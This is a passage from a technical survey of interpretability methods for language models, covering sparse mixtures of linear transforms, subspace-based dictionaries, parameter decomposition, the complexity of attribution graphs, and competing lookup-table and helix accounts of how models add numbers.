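Every term multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, so no single matrix can compute the sum from both positions. But once $v$ is fixed, the formula becomes a rotation of the first position by $v$. A unit that detects "two days" and then applies a matrix to the day therefore suits the task well. This approach needs a separate matrix for each number of days, but not for each starting day.

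Real models may not add weekdays this way. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B first adds ordinary numbers and later converts the sum to a weekday. The weekday example still illustrates what multidimensional units can express, and the same reasoning applies to the circles on which Llama 3.1 8B represents numbers.

### A sparse mixture of linear transforms

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary update published by Anthropic in 2025, replace an MLP layer with units of this kind. They call the design MOLT. For an input $x$ from the residual stream, its output is

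$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The factor $\phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)$ is a gate with encoder direction $e_t$ and threshold $b_t$. It works like a transcoder latent's activation, except that it multiplies $U_tV_tx$, which depends on the input, instead of a fixed decoder direction. $V_t$ reduces the input to a small number of coordinates, and $U_t$ maps them to a contribution to the output. The number of coordinates is the rank of the transform.

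In the weekday example, the gate would respond to "two days", $V_t$ would read the two coordinates of the starting day, and $U_t$ would write the rotated coordinates, so a rank of two would be enough.

Lindsey and colleagues train a MOLT as they would a per-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLP's output while keeping few units active. The penalty on each transform is

$$\phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\;\lVert U_tV_t\rVert_F$$

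where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Without this factor, training could avoid the penalty by making the gate's value tiny and the matrix huge. The decoder norm does the same job in a transcoder's penalty.

The matrices take up most of the parameters. A transform of rank 32 has 64 vectors in its matrices alone, compared with two for a per-layer transcoder latent. The best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a mixture of ranks, with two transforms of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32 for every one of rank 512. In these proportions, each rank uses an equal share of the matrix parameters. The mixture did better than giving every transform the same rank with the same total number of parameters, though the researchers had not searched the possible allocations fully. With this mixture, a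 MOLT with as many parameters as a transcoder with 10 million latents would have only about 120,000 transforms.

### Error and sensitivity

The researchers trained MOLTs and transcoders of matching sizes on Haiku's middle layer. With the same number of active units, the MOLTs had a much lower reconstruction error. The smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute (32 times as many parameters and 32 times as many training steps). The transcoders seemed to stop improving at the largest scales, although the researchers say poor tuning could explain this.

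However, two explanations with the same number of active units are not equally simple. One active transform of rank 32 uses about 32 times as many parameters as one active latent, and a transform of rank 512 uses about 512 times as many. Comparing the error at equal numbers of active parameters would be a stricter test of sparsity. The result for compute is less open to this objection because it concerns the total compute used in training.

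A replacement layer can also have a low error and still work differently from the original. The lookup table and the rotation both send all seven days to the right place, but they respond differently to a small change in the input. If the input moves slightly from Monday towards Tuesday, the rotation moves the output the same distance from Wednesday towards Thursday. The lookup table's output stays at Wednesday, because the change is at right angles to the Monday latent's direction and so doesn't affect the latent's activation.

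The Jacobian captures this difference. It is the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For a transcoder with encoder directions $e_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$, it is

$$J = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,e_i^\top$$

as long as no latent crosses its threshold. Each term has rank one, so the rank of the sum cannot exceed the number of active latents. Twenty active latents can respond to changes in at most 20 independent directions, while twenty transforms of rank 32 could respond in more than 600. In the weekday plane, the Jacobian of the lookup table has rank one and a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with that of the rotation.

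Lindsey and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MOLTs with that of the original MLP layer in Anthropic's 18-layer research model. At equal numbers of active units, MOLTs matched the original much more closely than transcoders did. The match worsened as transcoders grew, while it stayed more stable as MOLTs grew. They attribute the MOLTs' advantage to the limit on a transcoder's rank.

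Compared with the reconstruction error, this is better evidence that a MOLT computes its output in a similar way to the MLP. But it covers only very small changes and is averaged over many inputs, so a lookup table may describe some computations better. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B behave like seven separate states, which is closer to a lookup table than to a rotation.

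### Transforms as labels on edges

A transform has no fixed output direction, so it cannot serve as a node in the way that a transcoder latent does. Lindsey and colleagues instead use sparse autoencoders to supply the nodes before and after the layer, and label each edge with the transforms that carried it. The strength with which transform $t$ connects a source latent with decoder $d_s$ to a target latent with encoder $e_r$ is

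$$e_r^\top\, U_tV_t\, d_s$$

Multiplying this by the source's activation and the gate's value gives the part of the edge that passes through the transform on a particular prompt. The researchers compare transforms to attention heads. The formula describes what a transform passes on but not why its gate opened, just as a graph with frozen attention doesn't explain why heads attend where they do. A full explanation would need separate edges into the gate.

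Another way to study a transform is to look for pairs of latents it connects most strongly. The researchers found these pairs hard to interpret, probably because many strong connections are interference between latents that are rarely active together. Attribution graphs worked better, since they show only connections that matter on an actual prompt.

The conditions that opened the gates were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents. Gates in early layers responded to particular tokens, and those in later layers responded to more abstract properties of the context. Higher-rank transforms tended to be active more often. For example, one responded to full stops and another to Spanish text.

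The role of a transform was not always clear. Many edges passed through transforms that respond to common words such as "is" or "Assistant", which reveal little about the computation. Other transforms repeated what the nodes already showed. For example, a "France" latent fed a "Paris" latent through a "France" transform. One might have hoped instead for a general "capital of" transform that also worked for other countries. The labels on each edge also made the graphs more unwieldy than transcoder graphs. For these reasons, the researchers do not yet claim that MOLTs are strictly better than transcoders.

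A sparse autoencoder always misses part of the activation. They also suggest using a MOLT to write this missing part as a sum over pairs of a source latent and a transform, though they had not yet tried it. Some of these pairs could represent concepts that are too rare to have their own latent but can be built from a common feature and a common operation.

Barez and colleagues describe MOLT as a shift from extracting features to extracting transformations, and give modular addition as a task that suits it. This solves only half of the original problem, because if the nodes are still ordinary latents, those latents can tile the circle of weekdays. Graphs for Monday and Thursday would then have the same "add two days" label on their edges but different latents at both ends.

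### Full-rank transforms with shared parameters

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, independently developed a similar design called Mixture of Decoders. They keep an encoder of the same size and type as the original MLP's, which produces hidden units $z$, and replace the decoder with a sparse mixture of up to about 86,000 matrices. Storing that many separate matrices would be impractical, so every matrix is a version of one shared matrix $D$:

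$$W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n), \qquad f(x) = \sum_n a_n\,W_n^\top z$$

The vector $c_n$ rescales each output coordinate, and $a_n$ is the gate, which is zero for all but a few matrices. If no entry of $c_n$ is zero, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$. Each matrix can therefore have the full rank of the original decoder, even though it requires storing only one extra vector and its gate.

Oldfield and colleagues tested the design on four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, it preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders with the same number of active units. It also did better than skip transcoders, which add one linear map that is always active. Its individual units were about as good as transcoder latents at detecting topics such as categories of news.

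For the weekday example, however, this sharing is a serious restriction. Two of these matrices applied to the same hidden units give outputs that differ only by a rescaling of coordinates, and no such rescaling can turn a rotation by 51 degrees into one by 103. The hidden units would have to perform the rotation, and they are dense, nonlinear and no easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. In a MOLT, each transform has its own matrices, so it can rotate by its own angle. Lindsey and colleagues similarly suspect that separate low-rank transforms have more limited and interpretable roles, but say that the comparison needs more work.

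A more radical option is to train the language model with such units from the start, so that it needs no replacement. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced each MLP layer with a large pool of linear neurons and a gate that selects a few of them for each token. Each neuron is a rank-one matrix, and together the selected neurons apply a low-rank linear map. In models with up to 4 billion parameters, these layers were at least competitive at predicting text with standard layers trained with the same compute. Adding a nonlinear function such as ReLU to the neurons made the predictions worse. Schug studied the interpretability of the maps only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, where similar maps processed related words, such as the names of different characters. Training with these units avoids the question of whether a replacement is faithful, but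 it cannot be used to explain a model already trained with standard layers.

### Dictionaries made of subspaces

The other half of the repair is to give the nodes several dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a dictionary called SASA, whose units are groups of directions. Group $k$ reads $r$ coordinates from an activation $h$:

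$$p_k(h) = E_k h$$

The gate compares the lengths of these coordinate vectors and keeps the $s$ longest. It sets every other group to zero. The reconstruction is

$$\hat h = \sum_{k\ \text{kept}} D_k\,p_k(h)$$

The length of the vector $p_k(h)$ gives the intensity of a feature, and its direction gives the position within the feature. A group incurs no extra penalty for using both coordinates of a circle, and its coordinates can be negative, so a single group can cover the whole circle.

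The groups all have the same width, but features differ in dimension. The training loss therefore penalizes the nuclear norm of each group's matrix $D_kE_k$, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions). This discourages a group from using dimensions that contribute little.

### Why extra directions lower the loss

Dalili and Mahdavi also prove a more precise version of the earlier argument that sparsity penalties favour a finer tiling. They consider a dictionary whose directions already form a basis of the feature's subspace, so it can reconstruct every point there exactly. They show that adding another direction inside the subspace still lowers the average loss under an $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the activations.

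For example, suppose a point in a plane lies at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two basis directions, and the penalty is 0.1 times the total activation. The table gives the lowest loss with and without an extra direction along the diagonal.

| Directions available | Best activations | Half the squared error | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two basis directions | 0.61 and 0.61 | 0.010 | 0.121 | 0.131 |
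| The same two and the diagonal | 0.90 on the diagonal only | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

The extra direction describes the point with less total activation, though it adds no points that the basis could not already represent. Each new direction likewise lowers the total activation for points near it. The proof covers every direction in the subspace except the basis directions and their opposites, provided the penalty is not too large.

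The proof doesn't cover dictionaries that keep only the $k$ largest activations, or the tanh penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for transcoders. But in simulations with known features, dictionaries that keep the $k$ largest activations also split features. When Dalili and Mahdavi cut the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the number of latents needed to account for most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647. For a four-dimensional feature, it stayed near 8.

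For SASA itself, they prove that the best solution uses one group for the whole feature and that this group spans exactly the feature's subspace. The proof assumes a single feature, values spread evenly over a sphere and a small enough penalty. It does not cover activations with several features at once, where the gate must also pick the right groups.

### SASA on language models

The main experiment used GPT-2, with 4,096 groups of six directions each and 20 groups active per token. The ordinary dictionaries used for comparison had the same total number of directions and 120 active latents per token, so both methods described each token with 120 numbers. This is a fairer match than counting a whole group and a single latent as one unit each.

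| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Average absorption, ten families of concepts | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automatic interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption occurs when the latents that normally represent a property are weak or inactive on some inputs and other latents represent it instead. To measure how well a dictionary identifies members of families such as weekdays, months, colours and countries, the researchers picked either one SASA group or up to six latents that best detected a family. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations to identify the member, such as which weekday the text mentioned. SASA's higher accuracy shows that a group chosen because it detects weekdays often also encodes which day it is,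 as a manifold node should.

The absorption scores for families are harder to compare because the researchers scored a whole group against single latents. In a separate test on the first letters of words, they scored single coordinates for every dictionary, and SASA again had less absorption. SASA's interpretability score may be lower because a group of related values is hard to describe in one short explanation.

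In Mistral 7B, the average positions of the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order inside one group. The model also uses the groups' subspaces. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed the month group's subspace from the activation, the probability of a month as the next word fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. In other contexts, adding a vector from the subspace raised that probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while control vectors barely changed it. These interventions test whether the group represents months in general, but not whether a particular position in it represents March.

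A group can also be too broad. One GPT-2 group responded to weekdays, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the group's six dimensions. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, this looks like a mixture of several features, since a word names a weekday or a month but not both. The nuclear-norm penalty does not reliably reveal a feature's true dimension. In simulations, it reduced the effective rank of groups that represented one-dimensional features only from 7.1 to 4.2. Finding the right subspace also does not explain what its coordinates mean, which Dalili and Mahdavi often had to work out by hand.

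Results from vision models suggest that the idea does not depend on the details of SASA. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested three other dictionaries that, like SASA, switch whole blocks of directions on and off. On artificial data made by adding up points from known circles, spheres and other shapes, single blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. In the image model InceptionV1, one block contained curve orientations, which earlier researchers had divided among many neurons and latents. The block also contained faster waves that repeat every 180 degrees or less, much like the ripples in Haiku's character-count curve.

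Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report that most concepts in the image model DINOv3 used two to four dimensions, even when the blocks had room for sixteen. They warn that block sparsity is unlikely to be the right assumption everywhere. Concepts in language models may use different numbers of dimensions, since images show a three-dimensional world and text does not.

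### From subspaces to graphs

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA only on residual-stream activations and did not use it to build a transcoder or an attribution graph. Fel and colleagues also applied their dictionaries to activations. A graph whose nodes are trained subspaces and whose edges are trained transforms remains a proposal.

The pieces would fit together naturally. Suppose that one group, with decoder $D_a$, represents the starting day, and that a later group, with encoder $E_b$, represents the answer. A MOLT transform between them connects their coordinates through the matrix

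$$E_b\,U_tV_t\,D_a$$

For the weekday example, this could be the rotation by 103 degrees. An edge between merged groups of latents needs the same kind of matrix, but here training would have found the groups. The contributions to a group's coordinates would still add up exactly, because $E_b$ is linear. The exception is the gate, which depends on the lengths of all the groups' vectors at once, so a graph could explain a group's position more easily than why the group was active.

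One could also train SASA groups to predict an MLP's output instead of reconstructing their input. Each active group would then apply the low-rank matrix $D_kE_k$, which makes it almost a MOLT transform, but with a different gate. A SASA group becomes active when its own coordinates are large. Modular addition needs a gate that responds to one thing, such as "two days", while the matrix acts on another, such as the starting day, and MOLT allows this.

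### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the model's own weight matrices into parts instead of training a separate network to imitate its layers. Its components can have any rank and span several matrices, so one component could in principle hold a whole rotation. An early method optimised full matrices for every component, which took too much compute for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore divides each matrix into rank-one subcomponents, with the intention of later clustering those that are active together.

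*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied an improved version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On each input, training marks some subcomponents as necessary and requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the others is switched off, fully or partly. This discourages splitting a two-dimensional mechanism. Suppose the method covered a rotation with many narrow subcomponents, one for each direction in the plane, and marked only one as necessary at a time. Leaving some of the others on would then make the output too large and turn it in the wrong direction. Two subcomponents that span the plane avoid this problem. In line with this argument, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available increased eightfold, while the number of transcoder latents in use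 grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size.

The evidence on multidimensional features is still thin. Parameter decomposition has recovered known multidimensional mechanisms in toy models. In the language model, however, Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs mostly from single subcomponents and seldom used their clustering method, which they had not tuned carefully. Any two independent directions in the plane of a rotation would serve equally well as its subcomponents, so a reader has to recombine the pair to see the rotation. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) has since extended parameter decomposition to single weight matrices in larger models, including Qwen-3-8B, by training it alongside a sparse dictionary of activations. Its components also have rank one. On Gemma 2 2B, a language model judge picked the odd one out among five text examples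 62% of the time with these components, but only 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with those from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

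## How much complexity single-latent nodes add to a graph

Merging latents, fitting curves and training new kinds of dictionary are worth the effort only if single-latent nodes make graphs much more complicated than the computation they describe. Researchers have published many figures for the size of attribution graphs, but none isolates how much of that size comes from dictionaries splitting curves into several latents, so this has to be estimated separately.

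### Measured graph sizes

In the dictionaries of Ameisen and colleagues, around a hundred latents are active on each token. Each can connect to many later latents, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

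A graph's size after pruning depends on the threshold, which is roughly the share of total influence to keep. The researchers varied the threshold on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG". They measured completeness, the share of the nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

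| Pruning threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

The largest graph has nearly nine times as many nodes as the smallest, and its last 99 nodes raise completeness by only 0.04. Much of a large graph consists of nodes that contribute little. Nothing in the table links these nodes to curves, and there is no obvious reason to expect a curve in an acronym.

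Other design choices also change the size of a graph a lot. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. For the image generator in *DifFRACT*, graphs for image latents started with an average of 1.8 million edges. Merging the copies of each latent at different positions cut this almost sevenfold, to 274,000, and pruning then cut it to about 20,700. The reduction from merging was possible because one latent appears in many places, which is a different kind of repetition from tiling.

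Figures for grouped graphs come closer to measuring redundancy. The pipeline in Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) typically starts with 600 to 5,000 latents, keeps 200 to 700 and ends with 30 to 50 named groups. In the 15 graphs that Patel and colleagues used for comparison, human annotators had put an average of 34 latents into 6.6 groups, or about five per group.

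Patel and colleagues also ran their automatic pipeline on different numbers of latents from the same graphs. It formed an average of 7.1 groups containing 27 latents when given the 50 most influential latents, and 8.3 groups containing 208 when given the whole graph. Grouping almost eight times as many latents added about one group, which suggests that most of the additional latents repeat a role already present. But the small increase is partly due to the pipeline's instructions, which allow new groups only in rare cases after the first 50 latents.

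Five latents per group is also not an estimate of how many nodes curves add to a graph, because the groups contain near-duplicates, latents for related words and successive versions of the same signal as well as any latents that tile a curve.

### What tiling adds on one prompt

A hypothetical example gives a rough sense of the missing number. Suppose ten latents tile one variable, as with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and eight tile a second variable that the model computes from the first. There are up to 80 virtual weights between the two families, but only two or three latents in each family are active at a given token in a prompt, so the graph has between four and nine edges where a merged graph would have one.

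The same reasoning limits how much complexity single-latent nodes can add. If every node in a graph belonged to a tiled curve with two active latents, merging would leave half the nodes and a quarter of the edges. With three active latents, it would leave a third of the nodes and a ninth of the edges. Even these reductions are much smaller than what pruning already achieves, and merging would shrink real graphs less, since many of their nodes represent words, topics and planned outputs that nobody has found to lie on a curve.

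Two things could increase the added complexity. A point on a two-dimensional surface generally lies between at least three latents, so surfaces need more nodes than curves. A variable such as the character count is also active on almost every token, so its extra nodes appear throughout the prompt. In the "aluminum" graph, Gurnee and colleagues found several position latents on each of the last two words.

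### What tiling adds across prompts

Single-latent nodes add more complexity when a reader compares graphs. With ten count latents in a row and two neighbours active at a time, there are nine possible active pairs. If all nine are equally likely, two randomly chosen prompts share no count latent in 56 of 81 cases (69%), even though the mechanism is the same.

Reading the weights directly avoids this problem, because virtual weights don't depend on the prompt. But it shows all 80 weights, including many that the model never uses because they connect latents that are never active together. If the second variable rises with the first, the active pairs form a narrow band across the ten-by-eight table. With two neighbours active on each side, the band contains between 26 and 32 of the 80 weights.

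Such unused weights are a general problem, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. Millions of latents share the same residual stream, so nearly all of them have some connection to one another. When the researchers listed the strongest virtual weights of a "say a game name" latent, many of the connected latents had no clear relation to games. Their remedy is to weight each connection by how often its two ends are active together:

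$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from latent $i$ to latent $j$, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, and the averages run over a large sample of text. The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. With this measure, the list for the game latent became much easier to interpret. The researchers caution that the measure relies heavily on activation statistics, so some tiny weights rank near the top, and that it handles inhibition poorly.

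The second weakness matters for tiled curves. In the earlier example of eight latents on a circle, a target responds to the vertical coordinate, with positive weights from the latents in the upper half and negative weights from those in the lower half. If nothing else activates the target, it is inactive whenever the angle is in the lower half. The average of $a_i a_j$ is then zero for L225, L270 and L315, so their weights drop out of the list. The list now omits half of the rule "take the vertical coordinate", and the target looks like a detector for the upper half of the circle.

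Restricting the weights to one narrow task works better. Ameisen and colleagues collected the latents that are active on two-digit additions and found that most of the connections among them made sense. But the 18-layer model has 2,931 prominent latents on this task, which form about four million possible pairs.

### Pairs of latents in attention

Attention adds pairs of latents to the count. Kamath and colleagues' method, QK attribution, splits attention scores among these pairs, and their number grows with the square of the number of active latents. If 100 latents are active on each of two tokens, a single head has 10,000 pairs, and with 200 it has 40,000. Researchers sort the pairs by size and read the largest ones.

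One list is rarely enough, because attention depends on how a token's score compares with the scores of all the other tokens. Explaining why a head attends to one token can therefore require the lists for tokens it doesn't attend to. Kamath and colleagues don't yet have an automatic way to find the important negative contributions in those lists. A behavior can also depend on many heads. To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally" in the "Aunt Sally" text, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, so they suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

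Tracing which heads carried an edge adds further complexity. Between latents several layers apart, a signal can pass through a different head, or none, at every layer. With 16 heads per layer, five layers allow 17⁵ sequences, or about 1.4 million. Kamath and colleagues therefore compute edges only between adjacent layers, where each edge passes through at most one head at a time, although this adds steps to each path.

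The lists can still reveal simple mechanisms. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the relevant heads, "Mary" latents on the last token interact strongly with "token after 'Mary'" latents on "Sue", and latents for the name of an aunt or uncle interact strongly with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak. Kamath and colleagues add that several smaller interactions also contribute.

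In another case, they asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. The "yellow" and "banana" latents together raised the attention score in the first set and lowered it in the second, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the attending side of these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". Neither case involves a curve, and pairs of latents seem to be about the right level of detail.

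Tiling a variable with many latents multiplies the pairs without adding new ideas. Suppose ten latents tile the count and ten tile the line width. Each boundary head then has 100 pair weights, and three heads have 300, although only four to nine per head matter on one prompt. In the geometric account, each head rotates the same count curve by a different offset.

Most of that saving comes from the regularity of the curves. The score depends on the difference between width and count, so one offset determines a whole table. The small number of dimensions would not shorten the description by itself. Ten latents in a six-dimensional subspace cannot produce an arbitrary table, but six coordinates for each of 20 latents make 120 numbers, more than the 100 in the table.

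Researchers can also decompose a head's attention without starting from latents. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a method that finds low-dimensional subspaces in which features on the query and key tokens align, and attributes the attention score to those subspaces. The method also measures how much of the score is left unexplained, which is important when comparing complexity because a description can always be shortened by leaving things out.

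### 36 + 59 as a lookup table

Addition is a good test of the two kinds of description because detailed descriptions of both kinds exist for it. It is also unusually easy to study, because a plot of a latent's activity on all 10,000 sums shows everything the latent does on this task.

On "calc: 36+59=", Haiku works along several paths at once. In the path for rough size, latents for a first number around 30 and a second around 59 feed latents for combinations of rough sizes, which lead to "the sum is near 92". In the path for the last digit, latents for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 feed a lookup latent, written _6 + _9, which activates "the sum ends in 5". A third path has intermediate precision. Late latents combine the paths and promote 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

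Interventions mostly support this picture. Reversing the low-precision latents for either input disrupted the path for size but didn't affect the last digit. Reversing the _6 + _9 latent spread the model's answers over a range of about five. But the results for the last digit don't always match what the graph suggests. Reversing the latents for a first number ending in 6 gave 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the latents for a second number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

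The lookup latents can look like an example of needless fragmentation. Ten different pairs of final digits produce a sum ending in 5, so why not have a single latent for all of them? Ameisen and colleagues show that no latent could do this in one step. Before its threshold, a latent's input is a sum of one term for each number and a constant:

$$h(a,b) = p(a) + q(b) + r$$

It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

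because both sides contain the same four terms. Suppose that a latent is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. Both terms on the left are then above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The latent is therefore also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6, and it cannot be a pure detector for 5. The researchers call this the parallelogram constraint.

A lookup latent satisfies the constraint because it responds to a single combination. If a 6 and a 9 each contribute 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the latent activates only when both are present. A latent in a later layer can add up the outputs of the lookup latents for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on to detect any sum ending in 5.

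Transcoder latents therefore need some intermediate step between the two numbers and their sum. So do ordinary neurons, which also apply a threshold-like function to a weighted sum. The argument is weaker for models with gated MLPs, such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose neurons multiply two weighted sums and so can avoid this constraint. In such a model, a transcoder might need lookup latents for a step that the model performs differently. Even where the constraint applies, the intermediate step does not have to be a table of digits.

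### 36 + 59 as a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the shape of the representations. They studied three models and worked out most of the detail in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They found that the activation for a number $a$ fits the form

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

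where the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix that places the nine coordinates in the model's activation space. The number thus has a position on a line and on four circles. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, as on a clock face.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
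| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

With perfect precision, the last circle would be enough. But neighbouring sums are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring values are 36 degrees apart. Haiku similarly combines a coarse estimate of the sum's size with a precise estimate of its last digit, a comparison Ameisen and colleagues also make.

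Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, replaced the activation for that number with the fitted helix for the original one, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. At the best layer, the score rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the real activation and 3.09 with a polynomial with as many terms. The helix therefore contains most of what the model needs for addition. It did less well on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, where it had a smaller effect than the same number of principal components.

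The proposed algorithm for addition, called "Clock", has four steps. GPT-J represents each of the two numbers as a helix on its own token. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14–18 then produce the helix for the sum, and those of layers 19–27 convert it into an answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum matched the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

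Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs carry out the third step using identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, but they could not isolate this computation in the model. For Haiku, lookup latents do identify which pieces of information the model combines at this step to reach the sum, although they don't show that the ten last digits form a circle.

The latents also capture patterns that the helix leaves out. Some respond to answers that begin with 9 or 95, a pattern that no combination of the helix's four periods describes. Another promotes "simple" numbers, such as small ones and multiples of 100. However, Ameisen and colleagues accept that some of their less important latents, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, may be artefacts of an underlying periodic representation.

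The two studies cover different models, so neither can show that the other is wrong, but they do show that a description's apparent simplicity depends on how much of the computation it covers. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a number with only nine coordinates, but when they extended the account to individual neurons, they needed 4,587 neurons with 27 fitted values each, or about 124,000 values in all. The fits gave roughly 75% of the performance of the neurons' real values. A geometric account of the whole computation is therefore not necessarily smaller than one with 2,931 latents and their connections.

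### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues regard any true description that people can understand as a real achievement, and they do not claim that graphs of single latents are wrong. They object to stopping at such graphs when the model has further structure, because readers are then left with the complexity tax. They expect that reducing this tax in some other tasks will require hierarchies of concepts or large-scale patterns in the weights instead of curves.

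The linebreaking study supports the argument well, because a few rotations replace whole tables of latent pairs. How far the argument extends is less clear. It assumes that the separate latents contain no information beyond a position on the curve, and there are reasons to doubt this.

Gurnee and colleagues found three latents that are all active at about 20–45 characters. One responds at every line width, another prefers long lines, and the third is strongest when the line is close to its limit. Merging them into a single "character count" node would hide these differences in sensitivity to width. If the model uses the combination of count and width, the extra latents describe something real. If they exist only because the dictionary had spare capacity, they add unnecessary complexity to the graph. The study does not establish which explanation is right.

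Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes learned count latents with very similar ranges. This makes it less likely that larger dictionaries would keep cutting the curve into finer pieces and add complexity without limit. They suggest the ranges are similar because the start of the line, where the count is zero, gives every dictionary the same reference point. But the model doesn't necessarily use these divisions. Training with the same loss on the same activations could produce the same ten pieces each time, even if every attention head treated the curve as continuous.

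Extra nodes can also reflect real structure in the model. The latents for answers beginning with 95 do not correspond to any position on the helix, and the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B behave like seven separate states, so seven nodes may describe them better than one circle. Extra detail is unnecessary complexity only when it makes no difference to what the model does.

### How to measure the cost

Researchers could measure the added complexity directly by comparing the two descriptions of one task in one model. Linebreaking is the obvious candidate because they can generate text with any character count and line width. They would build graphs for many combinations, then make a second version of each that merges only the latents that tile a known variable and keeps near-duplicates separate. The difference in size would then be due to curves alone, which is not true of any figure for grouped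 graphs so far.

Both versions would have to be equally accurate, or the one that left more out would look simpler. The count would also have to include the contents of each node and edge. A merged edge is a matrix or a more general map, so replacing a table of 80 weights with a merged edge that needs 100 numbers does not remove much complexity. Comparisons between MOLTs and transcoders at equal numbers of active units have the same problem.

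The number of groups also must not be a free choice. Arora and colleagues pick the number of clusters by hand, so the ratio of latents to clusters in their graphs would mostly reflect that choice.

The most informative result would be how each description grows as prompts are added. In the example with ten and eight latents, a single-latent description starts with four to nine edges and grows until it includes every pair that is ever active together, which could be from about 30 pairs to all 80. A merged description should stop growing once a few prompts have determined the map. If the map had to be revised for each new range of counts, a single map would be the wrong summary, and keeping the latents separate would be justified. Repeating the test with dictionaries of several sizes would show whether the gap between the two descriptions levels off, as the similar ranges in Haiku suggest,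 or widens with every larger dictionary.

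## Whether the latents of one manifold can be found and grouped reliably

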